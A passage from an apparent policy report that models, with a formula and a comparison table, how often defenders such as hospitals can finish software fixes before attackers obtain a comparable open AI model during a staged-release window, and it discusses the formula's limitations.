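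0.5 ÷ 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.110

The table compares this with some other cases, including Commey's starting values of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers.

| Case | Defenders' rate | Attackers' rate | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's example | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| Window twice as long | 0.5 | 4 | 2 years | 11% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 1 year | 20% |
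| Starting values | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| Starting values, short window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% |

Doubling the window in Commey's example barely raises the defenders' chance, because attackers will nearly always have found a substitute within the first year. Even an endless window could not raise that chance above one in nine, whereas doubling the defenders' speed nearly doubles it. The length of the window matters much more with the starting values, because attackers are slower and defenders can use the extra time.

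The measured release lag gives a rough idea of where real cases might fall. If attackers simply wait for the next suitable open model, and the wait averages 5.5 months (the middle of AISI's range for hacking), their rate is about 2.2 a year. Defenders with Commey's starting rate would then have at most a 53 percent chance of being ready first, however long the developer delayed the public release.

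The formula probably overstates the benefit of short windows, because it assumes a constant rate, which lets some defenders finish in the first few days. It gives a hospital a 42 percent chance of a head start from a three-month window, even if the hospital always needs at least three months to test and install a software fix and so would get no head start. The formula also describes a single typical deployment, and it leaves out fixes that do not work and the possibility that one of the selected defenders leaks the model. A hospital that is not on the developer's list has to wait for the public release, when attackers can download the model too.
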